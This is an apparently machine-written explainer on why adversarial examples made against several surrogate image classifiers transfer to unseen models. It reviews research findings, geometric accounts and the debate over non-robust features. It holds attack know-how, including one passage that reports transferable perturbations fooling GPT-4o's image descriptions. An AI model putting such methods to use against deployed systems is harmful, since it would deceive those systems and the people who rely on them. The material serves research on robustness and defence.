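# Why attacking several surrogate models makes adversarial examples transfer better

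## What does it mean to attack several surrogate models at once?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person notices little or nothing. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which may mislabel a photograph of a snail once a faint pattern of noise is added. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one built to fool a model the attacker holds will often fool a model the attacker has never seen. Transfer is more likely if the attacker builds the example against several models together. Researchers have offered at least four explanations for this.

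### The setting

An image classifier f takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each label it knows. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(f(x), y) = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to y. This loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Training changes the model's internal weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

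The attacker uses the input gradient to decide how to change the image. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. The attacker also keeps the change within a limit, the perturbation budget ε, so that the altered image still looks like the original. Most papers cap the change to each pixel value (a bound on the "ℓ∞ norm"). A common budget is 16/255, which lets each value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

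The basic gradient attack runs as follows, with the settings that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use in their review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step (1.6/255) in the direction of its sign.
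4. Pull back any pixel value that has left the budget.
5. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in one step. MI-FGSM takes several steps and adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients, not just the latest one. It is the main attack in several experiments below.

A surrogate model is one whose gradients the attacker uses. The target model is the one the attacker wants to fool without access to its internals. An adversarial example built on surrogates transfers if it also fools a target. The attack success rate on a model is the share of adversarial examples that fool it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

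An attack that fools its surrogate on almost every image may still transfer poorly. In the benchmark, the ten-round attack without momentum fools its surrogate, a network called ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but it fools another network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. The simpler one-step attack fools the surrogate on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra rounds fit the image to the peculiarities of one surrogate.

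Papers differ on the sign of the loss. From here on, the attacker always maximises. An untargeted attack maximises the loss on the true label, and a targeted attack maximises the negative of the loss on the chosen label. Some papers minimise the negated loss instead; *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives the negative cross-entropy as a common choice for untargeted attacks. A "minimum" in such a paper is the attacker's optimum, so the "flat minima" of that title are flat maxima in the convention used here.

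### One example, several surrogates

Given surrogates f₁, …, fₙ, an ensemble attack builds a single adversarial example x′ against all of them. Its objective is the average of their losses:

maximise (1/n) × [L(f₁(x′), y) + L(f₂(x′), y) + … + L(fₙ(x′), y)], with x′ within ε of x.

The procedure stays the same, except that the attacker computes n gradients in each round and averages them. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues) gives the general version, in which each surrogate's gradient has a weight; equal weights give the plain average. Many attackers, including Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, instead average the logits and then compute a single loss.

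Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the loss gradient is (3, 1) for surrogate A and (1, −2) for surrogate B. An attack on A alone raises both values. To a first approximation, each unit of step changes A's loss by 3 + 1 = 4 and B's by 1 − 2 = −1, so the attack slightly improves B's prediction. An ensemble attack averages the two gradients to get (2, −0.5), so it raises the first value and lowers the second. A's loss now rises by 3 − 1 = 2, half as much as before, and B's rises by 1 + 2 = 3.

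Against an unseen target C, the ensemble step can do better or worse than the attack on A, depending on C's gradient. If C's gradient is (2, −1), the ensemble step raises C's loss by 3, while the attack on A would have raised it by 1. If C's gradient is (1, 2), the ensemble step lowers C's loss by 1, while the attack on A would have raised it by 3. Because C is not part of the objective, the algebra of averaging cannot explain why ensembles transfer better. The explanation has to include how real models resemble each other.

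### The first ensemble experiment

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Earlier studies of transfer had mostly used small datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but this study used ImageNet, which has a thousand labels. The researchers used five classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested the attacks on 100 images that all five classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they hand-picked a target label for each image that was far in meaning from the true one. They attacked each classifier in turn, using the other four as surrogates.

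Unlike in the set-up above, the ensemble averaged the surrogates' probabilities rather than their losses, and the researchers set no hard limit on how much each pixel value could change. They reported the distortion afterwards, as the root mean square change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

The table shows success rates in percent for the best single surrogate of the four and for all four attacked together. Each percentage point corresponds to one image.

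| Target | Untargeted: best single | Untargeted: four together | Targeted: best single | Targeted: four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81 | 100 | 5 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 87 | 99 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 98 | 2 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 81 | 94 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

In the untargeted case, the single surrogates already worked well, and against GoogLeNet the ensemble did no better than VGG-16 alone. The paper's text says that 12% or more of images were still classified correctly after a single-surrogate attack, but its table has entries of 5% and 11%, so the ensemble's gain is a little smaller than the text suggests. The ensemble also needed less distortion, about 17 compared with 22 to 24 for the single surrogates.

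The difference is striking for targeted attacks. Attacks on a single surrogate almost never made another model predict the chosen label, while attacks on four surrogates did so for between a tenth and nearly half of the images. Higher distortion does not explain the difference. The ensemble's targeted images had a distortion of about 30, more than the single-surrogate images in the paper's main comparison, but an appendix repeats the single-surrogate attacks at about 31, and they still succeed at most 5% of the time. The table uses those figures.

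The same attack did not always fool its own surrogates, each of which gave the chosen label on between 63% and 99% of images. Iteration also mattered, since one-step attacks on the ensemble did no better at targeted transfer than one-step attacks on a single model. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a straight line through input space passes through too few labels. They also found that the models' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the ensemble's success harder to explain.

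They then tested their images on Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier they knew nothing about. By their own subjective judgement, 18% of the targeted images made with an ensemble received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. This comparison is weaker because the ensemble's images were also more distorted (about 31 versus 24).

### The same comparison ten years on

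The benchmark of Wang and colleagues allows a cleaner test, because both attacks use the same 1,000 images, budget, step size and number of rounds. One attack runs MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, and the other runs it on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. All four are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The fair targets are the benchmark's four vision transformers, because neither attack used any of them. Vision transformers are a different family of networks that relate patches of the image to one another.

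| Target | ResNet-50 alone (%) | Four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5 | 32.2 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 52.6 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 65.3 |

Attacking four surrogates instead of one raises the average success rate from 22.8% to 54.4%. The benchmark does not include this attack on each of the other three surrogates alone, so the comparison shows a gain over one reasonable surrogate and not necessarily over the best one. The ensemble attack also computes four gradients per round instead of one. The gain was much smaller on a model trained on adversarial examples as a defence, where success rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%.

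### What a theory has to explain

In the 2016 figures, attacking four surrogates at once matches or beats attacking the best single surrogate on every target, and for targeted attacks it does many times better. This wasn't guaranteed, because a compromise between the four could easily have landed between the best and the worst of them.

When Yang and colleagues raised the number of surrogates from 4 to 20, the average success rate of MI-FGSM over eight targets rose from 72.6% to 93.2%. With a stronger base attack, the rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, a smaller gain because there was little room to improve. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports the same trend for every method it compares as the number of surrogates increases from 4 to 6 to 8.

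*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by a different Liu and Chen and their colleagues, tested the widest range of ensemble sizes. It used randomly drawn ensembles of 1 to 64 surrogates to run targeted attacks on seven other classifiers. The success rate followed α log n + C, where n is the number of surrogates and α and C are constants fitted to each case. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from 1 to 2. This rule cannot hold all the way to 100%. The clean logarithmic rise appeared with attacks that reduce the disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. Plain MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates but lagged behind, because the gradients increasingly cancelled out as the ensemble grew.

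In such experiments, the number and variety of surrogates tend to rise together, because the extra surrogates have new architectures (network designs). Yang and colleagues separate the two by comparing four surrogates from one family with one from each of four families, all of them convolutional. Two of their eight targets also served as surrogates in some of the ensembles, which inflates those ensembles' results. On the other six targets, the mixed ensemble averages 71.9%, and the single-family ensembles average 69.9% (DenseNet), 67.4% (DPN), 65.6% (ResNet) and 55.2% (VGG). Variety therefore helps, but by only two points over the best single family, and the choice of family matters much more.

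The effect is much larger when the added variety includes a model similar to the target. In another of their tests, against a transformer called DeiT-B, adding a fourth convolutional surrogate to three others gave 63.7% or 66.9%, depending on the model added. Adding a transformer instead gave 84.4% or 93.8%. The plain ensemble that Cao and colleagues use as a baseline also does worse on targets unlike its surrogates. With four transformer surrogates, it averages 70.5% on other transformers and 48.1% on a set of mostly convolutional networks.

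Finally, targeted transfer is difficult. The four-surrogate attack that fools the benchmark's transformers 32% to 68% of the time in the untargeted setting makes them output the chosen label less than 1% of the time, even with 300 rounds instead of ten. The 2016 rates were higher, at 11% to 46%, but that experiment had convolutional targets and allowed much larger changes to the images. The benchmark's cap of 16 on every pixel value keeps the root mean square change at 16 or below, about half of what the 2016 images used. Targeted transfer can still succeed under the tighter cap. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used 12 surrogates of a different kind (image encoders trained on pairs of pictures and captions) and a method other than plain averaging. They got OpenAI's GPT-4o to mention the chosen object in its description of 52% to 99% of the images, depending on the object.

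### Four accounts

In the first, geometric account, separately trained models share some vulnerable directions, and averaging their gradients keeps what is shared while cancelling much of what is peculiar to each model. In the second, the surrogates are a sample of the models that the adversarial example might be used against, so adding surrogates works like adding training data and narrows the gap between the attack's success on the surrogates and its success on other models. The third splits the error in transfer into two parts, the loss of the models' average prediction on the adversarial example ("vulnerability") and the spread of their outputs around that average ("diversity"). In the fourth, the best perturbations lie where the loss is flat and close to every surrogate's own optimum, so the attack weakens only a little on an unfamiliar model.

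## Do separately trained models share vulnerable directions?

When an attacker changes an input by a small step, a model's loss rises by roughly the length of the step times the length of the model's input gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the step follows the gradient and 0 when the two are orthogonal (at right angles). A step along a surrogate's gradient therefore raises a target's loss only to the extent that it also points along the target's gradient.

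The directions that many models share span a subspace, and according to this account, a perturbation transfers when enough of it lies in that subspace. The account doesn't cover what the shared directions consist of, but patterns that every model learns from the training data are an obvious candidate.

### Counting shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how large the shared subspace is. For a given image, they looked for as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that each fooled the surrogate, then counted how many also fooled a target model.

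Suppose the surrogate makes an error once its loss rises by γ. To raise the loss that much, a perturbation of length ε needs a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε|g|) with the gradient, where |g| is the gradient's length. (Tramèr and colleagues print this fraction upside down.) By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between one vector and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If each squared cosine is at least α², there can be at most 1/α² directions. Tramèr and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach this limit by choosing orthogonal directions that all have the same cosine with the gradient. Since they did not know γ in advance, they tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations.

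*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by several of the same researchers, extends the construction to attacks that cap the change to each pixel value. For four directions, the pixel values are split at random into four equal groups. Each perturbation goes against the sign of the gradient in a different group and follows it in the other three. Any two perturbations agree on half the pixel values and disagree on the other half, so they are orthogonal. Each raises the loss by 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 as much as a step that follows the gradient everywhere. With k directions, the fraction is 1/√k.

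The table gives the average counts per input in the 2017 experiments. DREBIN is a dataset of Android apps that a model must classify as harmless or malicious. Its features are either present or absent, so for this dataset the researchers flipped separate groups of up to ten features instead of using the gradient construction.

| Task and models | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
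|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| DREBIN, fully connected networks | 42 | 22 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so even 44 directions are a small part of the space. Random mixtures of the directions also fooled the fully connected surrogate 99% of the time and the fully connected target 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%.

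These counts depend heavily on the budget. In the formula k = (ε|g|/γ)², the term in parentheses is the ratio of the allowed perturbation to the smallest one that would work, so doubling the budget quadruples the count for the same model. The 44 directions all point partly along a single gradient, each with a cosine of about 0.15, so they are not separate flaws. The fraction of directions that transfers is more informative. It falls from over half for the fully connected networks to about a seventh for the convolutional ones, which are closer to the models in most later work.

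Many directions that fool one model do not fool others. Tramèr and colleagues tried another search, confined to the region around each image where the network is exactly linear. It fooled the surrogate on 93% of images, but only 17% of the resulting perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for a plain gradient step. The linear search can find smaller perturbations, which may explain part of the gap.

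### Distances between decision boundaries

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted label changes. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move from an image in a given direction to cross a model's boundary, and how far apart two models' boundaries were in that direction. They used three directions: towards the nearest test image with another label, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random input. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

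For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 2 would typically cross both, and the attacks used length 5. When the second network had been through adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop transfer. Adversarial directions computed on the support vector machine gave much larger gaps, which the researchers attributed to how their implementation handles several labels.

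The boundaries were also close together in random directions. This supports a simpler explanation for some of the transfer. If two models have boundaries at similar distances everywhere, an attack that overshoots one will often cross the other, whether or not its direction is special.

The same paper does give an explicit example of a shared direction. In a task with only the digits 3 and 7, the researchers subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3, without using any model, and moved each image along this difference towards the wrong digit. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's, again the least affected, from 99.9% to 76%.

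### Why averaging would help

If gradients have a shared part, a simple model shows why attacking several surrogates would uncover it. This is an illustration, not a description of real networks. Scale every model's gradient to length 1 and write it as

gᵢ = √a · s + √b · nᵢ, with a + b = 1.

Here s is a direction common to all models, nᵢ is noise specific to model i, and both have length 1. The shared part has squared length a, and the noise part has squared length b. We assume the noise is independent across models. An image has so many pixel values that independent random directions are almost exactly orthogonal, so we can ignore the overlap between any two noise vectors and between the noise and s.

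Now average the gradients of N surrogates. The shared part survives intact, with squared length a. The noise vectors point in different directions, so their sum has squared length bN, and dividing by N² leaves b/N. The average gradient thus has length √(a + b/N). Its overlap with the gradient of a new model comes only from the shared part and equals a. Dividing the overlap by the length gives

cosine = a / √(a + b/N).

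The cosine is a with one surrogate and approaches √a as more are added. It stays below 1 because even the pure shared direction does not include the target's own noise.

| Shared part a | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The illustration makes several predictions:

- Every added surrogate helps transfer, but by less than the one before it, and there is a ceiling.
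- The ensemble attack suits each surrogate less well than an attack on that surrogate alone. The cosine with a surrogate's own gradient falls from 1 to √(a + b/N), which is 0.57 for four surrogates with a = 0.1.
- A perturbation stripped of its shared part should still fool its own surrogate but transfer badly.
- Pairs of models with more similar gradients should show more transfer, and training models to have dissimilar gradients should reduce it.
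- The gain shrinks if the surrogates' noise is correlated, because averaging then keeps part of it.

No ceiling has appeared in practice so far. In the 2024 scaling study by Liu and colleagues, success kept rising by the same amount per doubling up to 64 surrogates. That would be surprising with a = 0.1, where going from 32 to 64 surrogates adds less than half as much to the cosine as going from 4 to 8. With a = 0.02, going from 32 to 64 adds slightly more than going from 4 to 8, and the curve bends only beyond 64. The steady rise therefore fits a small shared part better than a large one, though the comparison is loose because the study measured success rate rather than cosine. The study also found that success varied widely with the choice of surrogates when there were few of them. The model does not capture this variation because it treats surrogates as interchangeable.

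### Nearly orthogonal gradients, aligned boundaries

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers and reported that they were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of only 0.01 to 0.04 between any two classifiers. This seems at first to contradict the account.

Yet the models' decision boundaries were closely aligned. The researchers examined a plane through one image of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each of the five models gave the right label only in a small region, and the edges of these regions nearly coincided. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets switched to the same wrong label, "orange". This is one slice through one image, but the models shared mistakes on other images too. When attacks on VGG-16 fooled two models, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999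 possible wrong labels. In targeted ensemble attacks, on a plane containing the attack direction, the four surrogates gave the target label in overlapping regions, and the held-out ResNet-101 gave it in a smaller region with almost the same centre.

A small component shared by the models' gradients can reconcile these findings. Suppose model A has the gradient (1, 7, 0) and model B has (1, 0, 7). Their cosine is 1/50, or 0.02, so they count as orthogonal by the usual standard, but both losses rise along the first axis. This shared axis is easy to overlook because each model's loss rises seven times as fast along another axis. Cosines of this size are also unlikely to be accidental, since the cosines between unrelated gradients would average zero and all ten pairs in the 2016 table have positive cosines.

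Whether such a small overlap is enough for an attack to transfer depends on the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues also made much fainter attacks, with distortions of 1.2 to 1.6. These fooled the surrogate they were made on for every image, but the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The attacks that did transfer had distortions of about 23. For a perturbation of that size to move an image as far along the target's gradient as a faint attack made on the target would, its cosine with that gradient must be roughly 0.05 to 0.07. The measured values of 0.01 to 0.04 are of the same order of magnitude but too low.

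Several things could explain the gap. The faint attacks may use more distortion than they need. Iterative attacks also recompute the gradient at each step, while the cosines were measured only at the starting point. And some of the success doesn't depend on direction, since random noise with a distortion of about 24 made the five classifiers err on 14% to 33% of the images.

The illustration also shows that the ensemble's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with each surrogate's when four surrogates have orthogonal gradients of equal length. Liu and colleagues were therefore wrong to suggest in their 2016 paper that it would be almost orthogonal to each of them. Their results are consistent with the higher figure, since a single step along the ensemble's gradient fooled each surrogate on 83% to 99% of images and the held-out model on 77% to 81%. Single steps against one surrogate did about as well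 or better, at 75% to 93%, but they used a distortion of 23 to 24 instead of 17.

Newer architectures give similar cosines. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares the gradients of six surrogates with those of its target models, which include the transformers ViT, Swin and MaxViT. The average cosine between surrogate and target gradients is 0.024 with MI-FGSM. An attack designed to exploit weaknesses common to all the surrogates raises it to 0.032 and transfers better. The paper reports a much higher average among the surrogates themselves, 0.185, but this probably includes each surrogate's cosine of 1 with itself. If so, the average between different surrogates is about 0.02, the same as between surrogates and targets.

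*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) starts from the same premise for transformers, that models trained on the same data form shared decision patterns but have diverse gradients because their architectures differ. Its attack strengthens what it identifies as the common part of the gradient and suppresses the rest, and it outperforms two earlier attacks on transformers. This supports the premise only indirectly, because the attack could work better for some other reason.

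### Taking the shared part out

The most direct test of this account separates the shared part of a perturbation from the part specific to one model and tries each alone. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) trained ten copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in the randomness of their training. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels. They attacked the first copy alone, and then the other nine together. Averaging over nine copies should cancel most of the noise, so they treated the second perturbation as an estimate of the shared part. They removed this part from the first perturbation, which left a remainder specific to the first copy. They then tested all three on five further copies not used in the attacks.

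| Perturbation | Success on the first copy (%) | Success on five unseen copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the first copy | 68.3 | 46.7 |
| Attack on the nine others (shared part) | 63.7 | 59.5 |
| First attack minus the shared part | 60.2 | 20.3 |

The remainder works almost as well as the full attack against its own model but much worse against the others, as the account predicts. The nine-copy attack does slightly worse than the direct attack on the first copy but much better on the unseen ones. The pattern was the same with DenseNet-121 in place of ResNet-18.

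The two components are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add. From the published coefficients, the shared part makes up about 8% of the first perturbation's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.28 between an attack on one model and an attack on nine others. The true shared part would be somewhat larger, because an average over nine copies still contains noise. Putting N = 9 into the formula gives a ≈ 0.13. A value well above the 0.02 for ImageNet models is unsurprising, because these are perturbations rather than raw gradients and the models are copies of one architecture.

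As predicted, attacks on more copies transferred better. Attacks on one copy succeeded on 45% to 47% of images against unseen copies, while attacks on two, four and nine copies succeeded on 51.9%, 55.2% and 59.5%. As the estimate of the shared part improved, the remainder's transfer rate fell from just under 30% to 20.3%.

He et al. then recombined the two components in different proportions. In the original attack, the model-specific component is more than three times as long as the shared one. Making the shared component twice as long as the specific one raised success on an unseen copy from 51.0% to 65.2%, while success on the first copy fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%. The single-model attack had evidently put most of its perturbation into a component that hardly transfers.

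The noise is not fully independent across models, however. An attack on four copies of ResNet-18 fooled new copies on 59.4% of images, but fooled three other architectures on only 50.7%. Some of the noise is therefore specific to the architecture, and averaging can remove it only if the surrogates have different architectures. The study is limited because the researchers trained each model for just ten passes over the data and used small images.

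*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar removal test within a single model, using a subspace computed from the network's trained weights. Removing that subspace from adversarial perturbations cuts their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same size cuts it only to 25.42%. Harmful changes are therefore concentrated in relatively few directions, as the account requires. The test does not show that other models share those directions.

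Experiments that change the models, not just the perturbation, give further evidence of shared directions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) penalises models during training when their gradients point the same way. This makes the ensemble more robust to transferred attacks, as expected if aligned gradients help to cause transfer. In *PubDef* (2023), a defender trains one model to resist perturbations made on a few public models. The model also resists perturbations from public models and attack methods that were not used in its training, which would make sense if transferable perturbations occupy a small common region. The same paper finds this structure mainly within families of models. Among models adversarially trained in the same way, perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24, notably higher than across families.

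### Where gradient similarity fails to predict transfer

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tracks gradient similarity and transfer as a surrogate trains. For every pair of surrogate and target, higher similarity went with lower accuracy for the target under attack (p < 0.001). But transfer peaked and then declined, while in many cases similarity stayed about as high as before, so something besides the gradient's direction must have changed.

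Transfer between two models also depends on which one is the surrogate, even though the cosine between their gradients is the same either way. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that a multi-step attack built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while the reverse attack succeeded on 15.9%. (Their text gives 19.1% for the reverse attack, but that is the one-step figure in their table.) They conclude that similarity between models is not enough to explain transfer.

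Attacks could transfer asymmetrically even between models that share vulnerable directions, because a target's loss rises with the length of its gradient as well as with the cosine, and some targets start closer to a mistake than others. If such differences caused the asymmetry, the models should fall into a consistent order from easy to hard targets. VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 follow such an order. VGG-13 is the easier target in both of its pairs, and DenseNet-121 is the harder target in both of its pairs. But the same order would appear if VGG-13 were a poor surrogate, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these figures.

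*FlyHack* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the illustration. It compares models of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of the real brain, with ordinary convolutional networks. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average gradient cosine of −0.08, yet 50% of attacks transferred among them under a fixed budget, and 29% when the budget was scaled to each surrogate. In the illustration, the average cosine cannot be negative, and attacks between models with gradients this dissimilar should not transfer at all. The fly models had more similar gradients, with an average cosine of 0.14. Their attacks transferred more often than the convolutional networks' under the fixed budget (61%), but less often under the scaled one (15%). The evidence on convolutional networks is thin, since the study included only two at each of three sizes. Still, it suggests that whatever makes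 an attack transfer does not always show up in gradients at the original image.

### Accurate models that do not share

Models trained on the same inputs do not always share vulnerable directions, even when they are accurate. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an altered version of the task of telling 3s from 7s. On the original images, a linear and a quadratic model were both over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

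A linear model cannot use this clue, because it only adds up weighted pixel values and neither pixel is informative alone. It still relies on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels together, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit. Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. Transfer therefore depends on models relying on the same features of the data, which low error does not guarantee.

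*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, for images a smooth generator produces from random noise, two accurate classifiers will usually have a small perturbation that fools both. If the two disagree on 2% of images, the guaranteed probability is only four percentage points lower than for a single classifier. This is consistent with the altered digit task, because the theorem guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists, not that an attack on one classifier will find it. In the digit task, the researchers made a shared perturbation by adding together the separate perturbations for the two models.

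An ensemble attack on both models would search for exactly that combination, which should also fool other models of either kind. It would transfer better than an attack on one surrogate, even though the two surrogates share no vulnerable direction. An ensemble can therefore also improve transfer by covering several separate weaknesses, without averaging away noise. This could explain some of the jump in success against the transformer DeiT-B when the ensemble included another transformer.

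## Why would models share weaknesses at all?

Two networks that start from different random weights still have the same task, usually the same training data, and sometimes the same architecture. Any weakness they share has to come from one of these. Most explanations involve the data, but some attribute the fragility to the data itself and others to how a network of limited size stores what it has learned.

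### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models learn patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define these patterns for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its values have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust is called a non-robust feature.

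For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.01 higher than normal when y = +1 and 0.01 lower when y = −1. Each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so one value alone is almost useless for predicting the label. But the noise in the average of all the values has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√3072, or about 0.002, so the average predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker can make the average match the opposite label by shifting every value by 0.02, about 5 on the 0–255 scale, towards that label. Models trained for accuracy on such images are likely to use the average, and the same attack would then fool all of them.

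To test whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Perturb each training image until this network gives it a chosen target label.
3. Replace the image's original label with the target label. To a person, the image now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

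They chose the targets either at random or by replacing each label with the next one in the list. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
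| Perturbed, next label in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned from them how to classify ordinary images.

The random-label result overstates the case somewhat. Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation can also add a faint trace of a robust feature, and he attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. The next-label version guards against this, because a network that relied on the visible content of its training images would wrongly give ordinary test images the next label. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the next label to 16.2% of test images and the correct label to 43.7%. When the researchers built the dataset from an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%.

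To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-label images made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified ordinary images most accurately were also the ones that attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled most often. The same held for targeted attacks. However, five architectures is a small sample, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results.

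### Flaws that belong to one model

Some adversarial examples do not transfer at all. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built them with an ensemble attack that pushes one ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong label and ten other ResNet-18s towards the correct one. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and used them to repeat the next-label experiment. The ℓ2 attacks in the table limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

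| Attack | Fools its own model (%) | Transfers to a new model (%) | Network trained on the images gives the correct label (%) | … gives the next label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack succeeds almost every time on the model it targets but almost never transfers to others. A network trained on the resulting images learns only their visible content. He concludes that ordinary attacks find features, but that "bugs", flaws of a single classifier, are also abundant.

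Besides removing what models share, the construction probably adds shared patterns for the correct label, because it pushes ten models towards that label. The trained network would then learn to associate those patterns with the next label, which would explain why it gives the correct label far less often than the 10% expected by chance. The ordinary ℓ∞ attack also supports the feature account less strongly than the original experiment did, because the network trained on that attack's images followed their visible content more often than the perturbation.

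Nakkiran also describes a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass over the data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

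In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that bugs do exist and that they never meant to claim otherwise. They see Nakkiran's result as support for their view of transfer, because the images that do not transfer also teach a new network nothing useful. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. They also accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that do not directly use non-robust features.

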